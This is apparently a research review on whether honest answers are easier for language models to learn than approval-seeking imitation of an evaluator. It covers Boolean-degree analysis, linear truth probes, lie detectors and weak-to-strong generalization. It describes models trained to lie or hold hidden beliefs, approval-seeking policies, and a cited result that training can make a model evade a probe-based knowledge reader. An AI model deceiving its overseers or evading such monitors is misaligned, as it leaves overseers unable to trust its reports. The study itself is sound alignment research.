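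The fits get worse on longer texts. For reviews of 1,024 to 2,047 words, SPEX explained 71% of the variation with an average of 82 products, while single words explained 59%. For DROP passages of 512 to 1,023 words, the figures were 55% and 48%. The unexplained variation could come from large products, many small coefficients on small products, or errors in the estimates, and these experiments don't show which.

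One case study used a modified trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track. GPT-4o mini got it wrong 92.1% of the time. SPEX found a product of four words that pushed the model towards the wrong answer: both occurrences of "trolley", together with "pulling" and "lever". Those words are typical of the original puzzle, so the model may have been repeating a familiar answer. This product is a degree-4 term, so it isn't safe to assume that the wrong behaviour is always the low-degree one.

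A separate line of work expands a model's output in logical ANDs and ORs of words instead of parities. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that the strongest 3 to 5% of these terms reproduce a model's output on all masked prompts with little error, and *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) also finds that few terms matter. The theory behind this work does not prove that language models are low-degree, because its main theorem assumes a limit on degree. According to *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026), one condition of the theorem is that the network has no AND terms above a certain size, and an AND of k words has Fourier degree k.

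### Do large products come with their parts?

If a model's large products come with smaller ones made of some of the same words, its function resembles a staircase, the kind of target that networks learn step by step. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, measured this on 20 examples each from the film reviews and an image-captioning task. They took the products with the largest coefficients and removed one word or image patch at a time from each. On average, more than 80% of the smaller products were also among the largest. Nearly every large product could be built up one input at a time through other products in this group, so the functions had a leap of about 1.

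An AND would also produce this pattern, since its expansion contains every smaller product of the same inputs. Butler and colleagues measured finished models, so their result doesn't establish that the models learned these functions in that order. They also included only cases where SPEX had already explained over 90% of the variation, which would have excluded any function with a large isolated product of ten words.

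ProxySPEX uses this pattern to reduce the number of model calls. It masks words at random, fits a collection of decision trees to the model's outputs, and calculates the Fourier expansion of the trees exactly. Decision trees are good at finding staircases because they split on one input at a time. The method matched SPEX's accuracy with about a tenth as many calls, and about 200 coefficients were enough for the fits. But the trees did badly in a simulation with ten random products of five inputs and no smaller terms. The conjecture about honesty predicts such isolated products, so ProxySPEX would be a poor test of it unless researchers also ran a method that doesn't depend on staircases.

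The inputs can be parts of the model instead of words. In another experiment, Butler and colleagues treated 96 attention heads (which move information between positions in a transformer) as inputs and switched them off in random combinations. Products of several heads accounted for a larger share of the weight in later layers. A precise version of the claim about the vault would require named features of a predictor as inputs, and a similar experiment could use them.

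### Average sensitivity

Average sensitivity is much easier to estimate than a full expansion. A researcher picks a random input, flips one randomly chosen bit and checks whether the output changes. With 10,000 such trials, the estimated probability of a change has a standard error of at most half a percentage point. Multiplying this probability by the number of bits in the input gives an estimate of the average sensitivity.

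Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, use a definition that also covers real-valued outputs. They take a quarter of the squared change in output from flipping each input, add these up over the inputs, and average the total over all possible settings of the inputs. As with the flipping probabilities for the majority and the parity, the result equals the sum of the products' sizes, each multiplied by the product's weight. Dividing it by the total weight of the non-constant products gives their weighted average size. This average is about 1.2 for the short film reviews in Kang and colleagues' experiment. For the HotpotQA texts, the terms up to degree 4 give about 1.6, and the figure rises to at least 2.4 if the unexplained 16% lies at degree 5 or above. A parity of eight sentences would give 8.

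Average sensitivity also limits high-degree weight. If a function outputs ±1 and has average sensitivity 2, at most 20% of its weight can lie at degree 10 or above, because more would push the sum past 2. The reverse doesn't hold, as the example of the rarely triggered schemer showed.

### Which functions transformers prefer

In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sequence one item at a time. They first measured the sensitivity of networks with random weights on strings of 20 bits. When they drew the weights from a wide range, transformers were far more likely than LSTMs to have low sensitivity. With the smaller starting weights that developers normally use, both had low sensitivity, and the transformers' was somewhat lower.

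Next, they trained both kinds of network on 1,000 strings of 40 bits with random labels. The sensitivity of both rose gradually during training, so the networks fitted the less sensitive patterns first. Once they had memorised every label, the transformers had learned less sensitive functions than the LSTMs. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, found a similar order in transformers trained on natural language. They built copies of a dataset that preserve interactions among words only up to a chosen size. The networks stopped improving on small interactions while they were still learning larger ones.

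The preference for low sensitivity doesn't determine which functions transformers can learn. Bhattamishra and colleagues found that transformers learned the parity of four bits among 40, even when up to 20% of the training labels were wrong, while LSTMs memorised the data and did no better than chance on new strings. The LSTMs learned the parity of all 40 bits, which the transformers struggled with. But the transformers failed on a parity of five bits among 100. Flipping a random bit changes that function's output only 5% of the time, compared with 10% for four bits among 40, but the search is harder because there are about 800 times as many sets of bits that could determine the parity.

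Bhattamishra and colleagues also tested both architectures on two sets of film reviews. Both again became more sensitive during training, but contrary to the paper's hypothesis, the transformers didn't consistently end up less sensitive than the LSTMs. The transformers' bias towards low sensitivity is therefore well supported for strings of random bits but less so for ordinary text.

### The reason in the loss landscape

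Hahn and Rofin attribute the bias to how precisely a transformer's parameters must be set to compute a sensitive function. Attention averages information over all n positions of the input, so changing one bit usually moves the result by only about 1/n. Flipping any bit reverses the parity of all the bits, so a network that computes parity must greatly amplify these small differences. It can do so with very large weights or with layer normalisation, which divides a set of activations by their spread and so magnifies their differences when they are almost equal. Even a slight change to the parameters can make these activations less equal, and the network then loses most of its sensitivity.

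They prove that if a sufficiently wide transformer outputs +1 or −1, a small random change to its parameters changes its output on long inputs by an average squared amount of at least about

average sensitivity / number of inputs.

For the parity of all the bits, this ratio is 1, the same error as always answering 0. The solution therefore lies in a very narrow pit in the loss, which gradient descent is unlikely to find. The ratio is about 0.8/√n for the majority and 10/n for a parity of ten bits. Both shrink towards zero as inputs get longer, so the theorem predicts no such pit for them.

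In Hahn and Rofin's experiments with inputs of 4 to 30 bits, the minima for parity grew steeper with length, while those for majority and for a single bit hardly changed. They also trained transformers on part of a random function of ten bits. The transformers filled in the rest with a function less sensitive than the original, and that function was also easier to fit with a flat minimum. Writing out the running parity after each bit removed the difficulty with parity even at lengths of around 300, because each step then depends on only two bits.

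The theorem matters for honesty only if the honest answer depends on a substantial fraction of the inputs at once. An answer that depends on ten facts in a long document is insensitive to most of the text, even if it is the parity of those ten facts. The difficulty in learning it would be finding the ten facts, not a narrow minimum. The theorem is also limited to very long inputs and transformers without causal attention, and it describes the shape of the loss without proving what training does.

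*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) extends the result, proving that, for long enough inputs, random transformers almost surely have some input on which no single flip changes the output. At practical lengths, transformers do learn to report the first bit of a string, although the theory implies they should be unable to, since flipping that bit always changes the answer. A result about the limit of long inputs can therefore be wrong about what transformers learn at practical lengths.

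The bias can help or harm. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) reports that Vasudeva and colleagues measured sensitivity beyond +1 and −1 inputs and found that lower sensitivity goes with greater robustness and flatter minima. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026), however, argues that the bias makes transformers worse at learning some functions from noisy inputs. Noise weakens products of many bits most. If each bit is wrong 10% of the time, an observed bit has a correlation of 0.8 with the true one, but a product of ten has a correlation of only 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. Training on noisy inputs therefore pushes a network less strongly to fit these large products, even when the true answer depends on them.

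### A proposed measurement for honesty

No one is known to have applied these methods to honesty. The design that follows is a proposal, and its numbers are illustrative.

Masking words would be a poor way to vary the prompt, because the honest answer to a question about a half-deleted passage is often "I can't tell". It would be better to give each sentence two complete versions and switch between them. In the vault example, let t again stand for the truth and a for what the camera shows, and let w be +1 if the evaluator knows the truth and −1 if not. A prompt can set all three independently. The honest answer is t. An approval-seeking model answers t if the evaluator knows the truth and a otherwise, which gives

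(t + a + wt − wa) / 2.

These answers differ on a quarter of the prompts. Honesty has all its weight at degree 1, while approval-seeking has half at degree 2. Approval-seeking is therefore the more complex policy here, but only because the prompt states where the diamond is. The choice of inputs can decide the ranking, as it did with truth, appearance and mistake.

A fairer test would supply evidence instead of conclusions. A prompt could contain 14 switchable sentences: six about what happened to the diamond, four about what the footage shows and four about what the evaluator has read. The designers would choose how these groups determine t, a and w, respectively. In some scenarios the truth could depend on the majority of the clues, and in others on the number of times someone swapped the diamond for a replica. Each prompt would have 16,384 versions, few enough to run them all and calculate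 every coefficient without sampling.

The researchers would then fine-tune two copies of the same pretrained model, one on true answers and the other on the answers the evaluator would approve. They would test each copy on new scenarios in which the two answers differ, and record the difference between its scores for "yes" and "no". They could then compare each copy's weight at each degree and its average sensitivity with those of the ideal policy, which they know because they wrote the rules.

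A trained model must be compared with the ideal policy its developers wanted, because the two can differ in degree. Suppose the truth is a parity of six clues and training never finds it. The supposedly honest model may then show only low-degree terms, and someone who measured only the model would conclude that honesty is simple. On real questions that no one can answer, the ideal policy's expansion is unknown, so this check is impossible. The results would also apply only to the sentences and frequencies used in the test, and a behaviour with a high degree over sentences could have a low degree over the model's internal features.

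The coefficients also wouldn't show how hard either policy was to learn. To measure that, the researchers would have to count how many examples each copy needed before it answered new scenarios correctly, and compare the counts for scenarios of different degrees. They could also train small networks from random weights on the same 14 inputs, given directly as +1 and −1. If the small networks needed many more examples for the high-degree scenarios but the pretrained model didn't, pretraining had probably already supplied the intermediate results.

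## Is truth easy to read from inside a language model?

If a pretrained language model already has a feature for whether a statement is true, the honest answer is a degree-1 function of the model's features, even if the answer depends on many words jointly. Researchers use linear probes to look for such a feature.

### Linear probes

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word) the model reads. In Llama 3 8B, the list has 4,096 entries. A linear probe classifies a statement as true if a weighted sum of these entries exceeds a threshold. Researchers usually choose the weights using statements they already know to be true or false, and leave the model unchanged. The simplest method takes the average activations for true statements, subtracts the average for false ones, and uses the differences as weights. These weights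 define a direction in a 4,096-dimensional space, and the probe measures how far along it a statement's activations lie.

A probe can't do much computation of its own. If the activations contained only two unrelated ±1 features, each along its own direction, the best linear probe for their product would be right on three of the four combinations, or 75% of the time. A probe that does much better is reading a product the model has already computed, though the model may not use it for anything.

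Many studies evaluate probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

### Truth directions

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) studied how three sizes of LLaMA-2, an old family of open models, represent simple statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". In the models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers correctly classified more than 95% of statements about the meanings of Spanish words as true or false. In the 7-billion-parameter model, representations of statements about numbers grouped by surface features, such as whether the statement contained the word "eighty", rather than by truth.

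A model that learns to predict text might represent how likely a statement is rather than whether it is true. Negated sentences help distinguish the two because a false one can be more likely than a true one. For example, the largest model rates "France" as the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in". For negated statements about Spanish words, truth and log probability had a correlation of −0.89. Probes trained to tell likely text from unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets of negated statements, so the truth probes must have used something other than likelihood.

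Marks and Tegmark also added the probe's direction to the activations for false statements and checked whether the model then labelled them as true. They scored the effect from 0 (no change) to 1 (the model is as confident as it is for true statements). In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction between the two averages, taken from statements about cities and their negations, scored 0.85 when added to false statements and 0.97 when subtracted from true ones. A direction taken from likely and unlikely text also scored 0.70 and 0.54 in the same two tests, and they couldn't explain why.

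The statements tested were all uncontroversial, so the direction might represent what people commonly believe rather than what is true. This matters for honesty because an honest policy and one that imitates common belief would give the same answer to every such statement.

### Truth and negation

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) found in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that two earlier kinds of probe "fail to generalize in very basic ways". One, trained only on affirmative statements, stopped working when the researchers inserted the word "not".

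Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain this failure. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. They approximate the activations by

average for the topic + τ × **g** + τp × **h**,

where **g** and **h** are two fixed directions. If every training statement is affirmative, p is always +1, so τ and τp are equal and the probe learns **g** + **h**. For negated statements, τp has the opposite sign. If the two directions are at right angles, the probe's signal there is proportional to

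(length of **g**)² − (length of **h**)²,

which is zero when they are equally long. The same thing happens to a network that receives both truth and appearance when the two always agree in training: it learns a mixture.

Training on both affirmative and negated statements lets researchers separate the directions. **g** alone separated true from false statements of both kinds with an AUROC of 0.98. It also worked for German sentences and for statements joined by "and" or "or". Bürger and colleagues found similar pairs of directions in several other models, but claim only that truth takes up at least two dimensions.

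The product q = τp is +1 when the underlying fact holds, for example when the city is in the country named, whether or not the sentence contains "not". Since p² = 1, the truth of the sentence is τ = qp, a parity of two inputs. The probe finds the sentence's truth easily because the model has already multiplied q and p.

Bürger and colleagues also tested their probe on lies that Llama 3 8B told while playing a role, such as an estate agent hiding a termite problem. The probe classified 104 clear-cut answers with 94% accuracy, although they had trained it only on simple factual statements. A probe fitted with logistic regression, a standard method, averaged 79%.

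### How training to predict text could produce a truth feature

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest why a model would represent truth. True statements tend to appear together, as do false ones, so a model that detects an error can better predict the rest of the text. Their one-layer transformer memorised individual facts within a few training steps. True and false statements became linearly separable only much later, which then lowered the loss. They also found supporting evidence in pretrained models.

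If larger models learn truth in this way, pretraining supplies the intermediate step that a network trained from scratch would have to find. This explanation applies to facts that text states often enough for a model to learn, so it gives less reason to expect an existing feature for whether a diamond is still in a vault after a complicated robbery. It is also consistent with a model learning other features that help predict text, including features for what particular groups of people believe.

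### Models trained to err on cue

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to give wrong answers in some contexts to questions they could answer correctly in others. They fine-tuned eight base models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 models. The training labels were correct when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and contained a systematic error when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, the Bob labels mark a sum as true only if its first digit is one too high, so 32 + 45 = 87 is labeled true.

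The researchers trained probes on prompts with "Alice", where the model answers correctly, and tested them on prompts with "Bob", where it gives wrong answers. A probe trained on Alice's prompts could learn either the correct answer or the model's own answer, because the two differ only on Bob's prompts. When tested on Bob's prompts, probes in the middle layers mostly followed the correct answer. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between Bob's wrong answers and Alice's correct ones.

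In a harder test, they trained the probes only on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. The best method reached an AUROC of 0.79. Following Bob gave 0.53 and a probe trained and tested on Alice's prompts gave 0.87, so the best method recovered about 75% of the gap between those two scores. Developers who can check only easy answers face a similar situation, although the researchers also knew the answers to the hard questions.

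In later layers, probes sometimes followed the model's output instead of the correct answer. This may be because the middle layers represent the correct answer and the later ones change it into Bob's. A linear probe can therefore read the correct answer from a model trained to say something else.

Success also depended on details of the prompts. For one model, Mistral 7B, the average share of the gap recovered fell from 63% to 41% when a varied mixture of question templates replaced a single template. A model that errs whenever it sees "Bob" may also just be following a learned reflex, so probes that work on it won't necessarily work on a model that deceives in pursuit of a goal.

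### Searching for truth without labels

Developers have no correct labels for training a probe on questions that people can't answer. Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which needs no labels. It presents each question twice, once with "yes" appended and once with "no", and looks for a probe whose two probabilities add up to one and are not both close to one half. A model's knowledge should satisfy this condition, because a statement and its negation can't both be true.

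Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. It assigns probability 1 to the "yes" version and 0 to the "no" version if a question has the property, and the reverse if it doesn't. The theorem doesn't determine which property a probe will find, so they tested this on film reviews.

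They added either "banana" or "shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Probes trained without labels then predicted whether the review was positive no better than chance, and many identified the random word perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt described a character, Alice, as an expert whom everyone copies, and stated her opinion of the review. The probes then predicted her opinion instead of the correct answer. Probes trained on correct labels still worked well, so information about the correct answer was present inside the model.

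It is surprising that a random word can affect these probes. Let r be +1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one, d be +1 for "banana" and −1 for "shed", and l be +1 if the appended answer is "positive" and −1 if it is "negative". The appended answer is correct when the product rl is +1. The two versions of a question have the same r and d, so those features cancel when a probe compares the versions. The change in l is the same for every question. Only products such as rl and dl can make the comparison differ between questions, so the random word's effect suggests that the model represented dl, the product of the irrelevant word and the answer.

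Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge a similar ambiguity about Alice. The probe might detect her opinion or only whether the word she uses matches the appended answer, and their experiment can't distinguish the two. Testing whether a model represents the evaluator's beliefs would require prompts that don't state them in the same words as the answer.

### Exclusive-ors of unrelated features

The exclusive-or (XOR) of two yes-or-no features is true when exactly one of them is true. If the features are written as +1 and −1, their XOR is their product, up to a sign. Samuel Marks doubted that language models would represent such products without a reason. He tested this and reports in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (2024) that they do.

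Marks put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of statements about cities, half of which contained "not", and gave them to the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. A linear probe could read the exclusive-or of the name and the negation almost perfectly, although the model had no obvious use for it. After Marks shuffled the model's weights, a probe could still read the name and the negation, but its accuracy on the exclusive-or was no better than the 75% it could reach from those two features alone. Training therefore created the exclusive-or feature, which doesn't arise automatically from having thousands of activations.

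Commenters questioned how general the finding is. The experiment used about 3,000 statements for 5,120 activations, and some probes on the shuffled network scored below 50%, apparently because the training and test statements were not fully independent. Marks repeated the tests with 10,000 inputs. Another researcher tried a different model on product reviews, where probes were over 90% accurate on each feature but at most 75% accurate on the features' exclusive-or. The researcher called this a low-confidence result, and the setting wasn't exactly comparable.

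When products of features can be read from a model's activations, some functions of the text become much easier to learn. A function with degree 2 in the text's features can have degree 1 in the activations. But a parity of ten inputs is still hard. A million features have about 500 billion pairs, and commenters expected larger products to be represented less often or not at all. Even if all 4,950 pairs among 100 bits were readable, a learner would have to choose five pairs that together contain the ten relevant bits. Only 945 of the roughly 2.5 × 10¹⁶ sets of five pairs do. A random set of five pairs therefore has about a one in 26 trillion chance of being right, compared with one in 17 trillion for a random set of ten bits.

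Products also make it harder to know which feature a probe has found. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to detect truth only on statements about geography, so that an unrelated feature, the topic, never changes. Truth and the product of truth with topic are then equal in every training example, and the probe learns both. If their directions are at right angles, equally strong and equally noisy, the probe does no better than chance on statements about other topics. A probe trained on affirmative statements can fail on negated ones for the same reason.

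These products are usually weaker than the features themselves. In Marks's data, the negation and the name lay along the directions in which the activations varied most and third most, while their exclusive-or became visible only from the sixth direction onwards. If the product is half as strong as truth, the probe's signal falls from 1 + ¼ in training to 1 − ¼ after the topic changes, but keeps the correct sign. Four such products, all changing sign at once, would cancel the signal. Researchers can reduce this risk by varying the training statements, but they can't vary every feature that a model might represent.

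### Tests on newer models

The early results came from small models and short factual statements. Newer tests use larger models and more realistic lies, and their results are less encouraging.

Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four lie detectors on 31 open-weight models with two billion to a trillion parameters. The detectors were two activation probes, a classifier based on the probabilities of the model's words, and a judge that reads the model's written reasoning. When prompts led the models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. Cooney also trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs that contradicted their answers, and used their written reasoning to verify those beliefs. Both probes and the probability-based classifier did much worse on these models. Only the judge still worked well, with an accuracy of 82% averaged over lies and honest answers. But the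 judge had an advantage, because the verification favoured models whose beliefs were visible in their reasoning.

Mallen and colleagues' models had also learned their errors through fine-tuning, yet probes recovered most of the knowledge stored in them. The difference may come from the probes, the models or the kind of error. Cooney's result still contradicts the assumption that probes which catch prompted lies will also catch lies learned in training.

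Asking a model directly can also reveal a lot. In 2025, the AI company Anthropic asked models to classify their own statements as truthful or not, including lies they had learned through fine-tuning. The models' average AUROC was 0.82, and Anthropic's best method raised it only to 0.88. But the training had taught these models to lie without teaching them to defend the lies consistently when questioned.

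All such tests need a definition of what a model believes. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) uses the answer a model gives consistently across five attempts when it acts as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie. It discards questions where that answer is wrong. This gives a clear standard for detecting when a role-playing model contradicts itself, but it excludes cases where the model's answer is more accurate than the human label.

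A yes-or-no truth probe may also be the wrong tool. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) criticise the assumptions behind existing probes and propose one with more than two classes. Even true statements can mislead. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) found that some models reliably deceive without stating anything false. A system that tells the vault's owner "the camera shows a diamond" may be telling the truth to hide a theft. To detect this, a monitor would need to predict what the owner will conclude, as well as check whether each statement is true.

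### Does a single direction make a value simple?

A 2026 forum essay, *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, argues that an AI can learn human values only if a small number of dimensions determine them. It applies a formula from research on learning goals from demonstrations. For 1,000 dimensions, the formula gives at least 20 billion demonstrations, and for ten dimensions, about 200 times fewer. But the formula gives a number that is sufficient for learning, and fewer might also be enough.

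One commenter pointed to models that became broadly malicious after fine-tuning on bad code. One or a few directions in their activations often controlled the change, which seemed to suggest that a model's understanding of morality takes up very little space.

Another commenter replied that a model probably has only one or a few directions for "elephant" too. Nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending a single number, because the number means something only to a model that already understands elephants, and the same applies to goodness.

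The commenter on the first side accepted that the understanding of goodness must lie in the model's weights, but argued that it can't be enormous, since a model that fits into eight gigabytes contains a decent one along with much else. They also guessed that fewer than ten components would explain most of the variation in how people judge actions.

The elephant reply seems right about description length. A direction in Llama 3 8B is 4,096 numbers, or about 65,000 bits at 16 bits each, while the model's parameters take about 128 billion bits at the same precision. But someone fine-tuning the model already has those parameters, so only the description length conditional on them matters, and a single direction would still be useful.

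The number of directions also doesn't measure degree, since a model that has computed a parity of ten inputs can represent it along a single direction. Keeping only the components that explain most of the variation isn't safe either. Suppose truth and the evaluator's belief are equally strong features that agree in 99% of balanced cases. Their common component accounts for 99% of the variation in the pair, and their difference accounts for the remaining 1%. Keeping only enough components to explain 95% of the variation would discard the difference, which is the component that distinguishes honesty from imitation.

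### What a readable truth implies for training

If a model already represents the truth along one direction, honesty has degree 1 in the model's representations, and training doesn't have to search for a parity. But if the model represents the evaluator's beliefs in the same way, imitating the evaluator also has degree 1, so degree favours neither policy.

When the labels are always correct and the evaluator never errs in training, the result depends on how strongly the model represents each feature. Let t be the truth and a the evaluator's belief, with strengths u and v and directions at right angles. If training adjusts only the final weights and starts them at zero, gradient descent gives each direction a weight proportional to its strength. The output's score is then proportional to

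u²t + v²a.

When truth and belief differ, the stronger feature determines the answer. If the truth feature is 1.5 times as strong as the belief feature, it contributes 2.25 times as much to the score. This calculation is only a starting point, because fine-tuning a whole model can change the features themselves.

Researchers could compare the two strengths on questions that people commonly get wrong, but not on the uncontroversial statements used in the early experiments. In the film-review experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, the character's opinion was more prominent than the correct answer, but the prompt stated that opinion and emphasised her expertise. The result might differ for an evaluator whose beliefs the model has to infer.

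Being able to read the truth from inside a model gives much less protection against wrong labels. The models that Mallen and colleagues trained learned to give Bob's answers even though a probe could still recover the correct ones. Developers could include a probe's output in the training signal, but a model may then learn to produce the right probe output without becoming honest. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) shows that training can produce a model that evades the paper's method of reading what a model knows. Keeping the probe out of training at least avoids creating this incentive.

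## Does fine-tuning favour the intended behaviour or the one that pleases the evaluator?

Even if a pretrained model has a readable feature for the truth, fine-tuning may teach it to output something else. Researchers can study this by fine-tuning a model on examples that several policies fit, then testing it where those policies give different answers. If the model fails the test, the training labels may have rewarded the wrong behaviour, as they do when an evaluator makes predictable mistakes, or the labels may have been correct and gradient descent reached the wrong policy more easily. Only the second explanation concerns learnability, so an experiment supports the comparison with parity only if it rules out the first.

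### Fine-tuning on correct answers

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, studied reward models, which developers train to judge other models' answers. A reward model receives an instruction and two responses, and picks the one that follows the instruction better. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-30B, an early open language model, on one kind of instruction and tested it on another, using 69 pairs of training and test sets.

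The model did well on many pairs of fine-tuning and test tasks. After fine-tuning on Python programming problems, it chose the better answer to 84% of questions about US history. After fine-tuning on easy Raven's matrices, which are pattern puzzles, it was right about 75% of the time on much harder ones.

Other test sets separate following instructions from behaviours that usually go with it. In one simplified example, the instruction is to name an animal that barks without answering in capitals, with a note that an answer in capitals would earn $100. The fine-tuned models often preferred the response that disobeyed. This isn't reward-following, because the $100 goes to an imaginary responder and has no effect on the reward model's own training. The models also preferred accurate answers when the instruction was to give inaccurate ones, and responses that repeated common human misconceptions.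 Clymer and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to recognise responses typical of internet text.

Wrong labels probably don't explain these failures. An undergraduate who checked samples from seven of the datasets agreed with 93.8% of the labels on average, and nothing suggests that the training examples favoured disobedience for money.

The correct judgements weren't hard to learn either. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on at most 650 examples of the same kind as the test, its accuracy was close to 100% on most test sets. Gradient descent could not learn a parity of ten bits out of 100 from so few examples. However, for some test sets, such as those on flattery, the researchers measured accuracy after removing the misleading cues. The model could judge those answers, but it may not have been able to learn to ignore the cues.

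### The preference for probable text

The rule "choose the response with the lower perplexity" explains many of the mistakes. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. Clymer and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model's choices matched this rule on 70% of test examples and the correct answer on only 66%.

The rule gave the right answer for 67 to 78% of training examples on average, depending on the type of test, so the model might have learned it as a shortcut. If so, models should rely on the rule more when it works better in training, but the correlation between their reliance on it and its accuracy in training was only 0.2. A shortcut this unreliable should also do little to delay the learning of a better feature. By Qiu and colleagues' formula, a shortcut that is right 67% of the time leaves 88% of the gradient on the feature that is always right.

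Clymer and colleagues' other explanation is that fine-tuning picks out features common in pretraining text, such as sounding like an agreeable person. They have only weak evidence for this and leave the question open. If this explanation is right, the models failed because some features were easier to learn than others, but because of how available those features were rather than their degree.

Larger models did better on tests that changed only the subject or the difficulty but, on average, no better on the tests designed to expose a wrong policy. Their mistakes also matched those of the perplexity rule more often. The models had only 3 to 30 billion parameters, so the trend may not continue in much larger ones.

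Fitting the training data more closely didn't help on examples of a different kind. On the 15 pairs selected for their benchmark, the researchers also tried a method that reads a direction from the model's activations, much like a probe built from the difference between two averages. This method improved on the perplexity rule by 12 percentage points out of a possible 48, while ordinary fine-tuning improved on it by 4. When training and test examples were of the same kind, ordinary fine-tuning scored 94% and the activation method 86%. The activation method was still close to chance or worse on 6 of the 15 pairs.

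Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a model could do well on all of these tests by imitating human judgements, so none of them can distinguish honesty from good imitation. The tests do show that training on correct labels for one set of questions can leave a model with a policy its developers didn't intend, even when it could easily have learned the right answers.

### Labels from a weaker model

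In the experiments of Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the labels themselves contained mistakes. The researchers, at OpenAI, fine-tuned a small language model on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the large model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling for the student's accuracy. They measured success by

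share of the gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 70%, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that copies the supervisor perfectly, including its mistakes, also scores 60% and recovers none of the gap.

In almost every setting the students did better than their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, a student from the GPT-4 family with a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered close to none of the gap with the weakest supervisors, but could recover more than 40% when supervisor and student were closer in size. Reward models trained on ChatGPT data usually recovered about 10%.

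These labels reward imitating the supervisor, as Christiano's argument about label errors implies, so with unlimited data, ordinary training should end in perfect imitation. The students beat their supervisors only because training stopped before that point. The intended answer was therefore easier to learn than imitation, at least for a time, even though the labels rewarded imitation.

Copying the supervisor's mistakes can greatly reduce how much of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling a student recovers. Suppose the questions have yes-or-no answers, the supervisor is right on 70% of them and the ceiling is 90%. If the student agrees with 95% of the supervisor's correct answers and copies half of its mistakes, its accuracy is 81.5% and it recovers about 58% of the gap. If it copies 80% of the mistakes, its accuracy falls to 72.5% and it recovers about 13%.

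Burns and colleagues saw this kind of decline during training. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen every training example once. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the share recovered by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks and about 5 on the reward models. But the researchers needed correct labels to find that moment, and developers wouldn't have those for questions no one can check. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from theory and recommends avoiding excessive training so that the strong model doesn't overfit to weak supervision.

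The researchers also added a term to the loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradict the labels. For the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical share recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The student copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, and in a few settings it agreed with the correct answers more often than with the labels it had trained on. The term helped little or hurt when the supervisor and student were close in size.

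Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to copy them. This is encouraging, but it may not hold for human evaluators. Burns and colleagues point out that these students had not been pretrained to predict what a small language model would say, whereas pretraining on human writing teaches a model a great deal about what people would say.

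### Making the mistakes easier to learn

To find out how much this matters, Burns and colleagues varied how easily the student could predict the supervisor's mistakes. In one experiment, on a set of science questions, they took a fixed list of features from a language model and gave the supervisor only some of them. The student received all of them, so it could reproduce the supervisor exactly, and it did hardly any better than the supervisor.

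They then replaced the supervisor's mistakes with the same number of random ones. The student became much more accurate than its labels, because it had no pattern of mistakes to learn. When they added random noise to the labels of a predictable supervisor, the student filtered out the noise but kept the systematic mistakes, so it was about as accurate as the supervisor's original labels.

In a more extreme test, the researchers fine-tuned whole language models and added to every prompt a sentence stating the supervisor's verdict and asking what the model thought. The model could then imitate the supervisor just by copying one word. The average share of the gap recovered fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 without the confidence term, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with it.

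This is the clearest evidence from fine-tuning that how easy a policy is to learn can determine which of the two a model adopts. The labels contained the same mistakes with and without the extra sentence, so both versions rewarded imitation, but the sentence mainly made imitation easy to learn. The test is artificial because real prompts don't usually state the evaluator's verdict, but a model that already represents what the evaluator would say might learn imitation about as easily.

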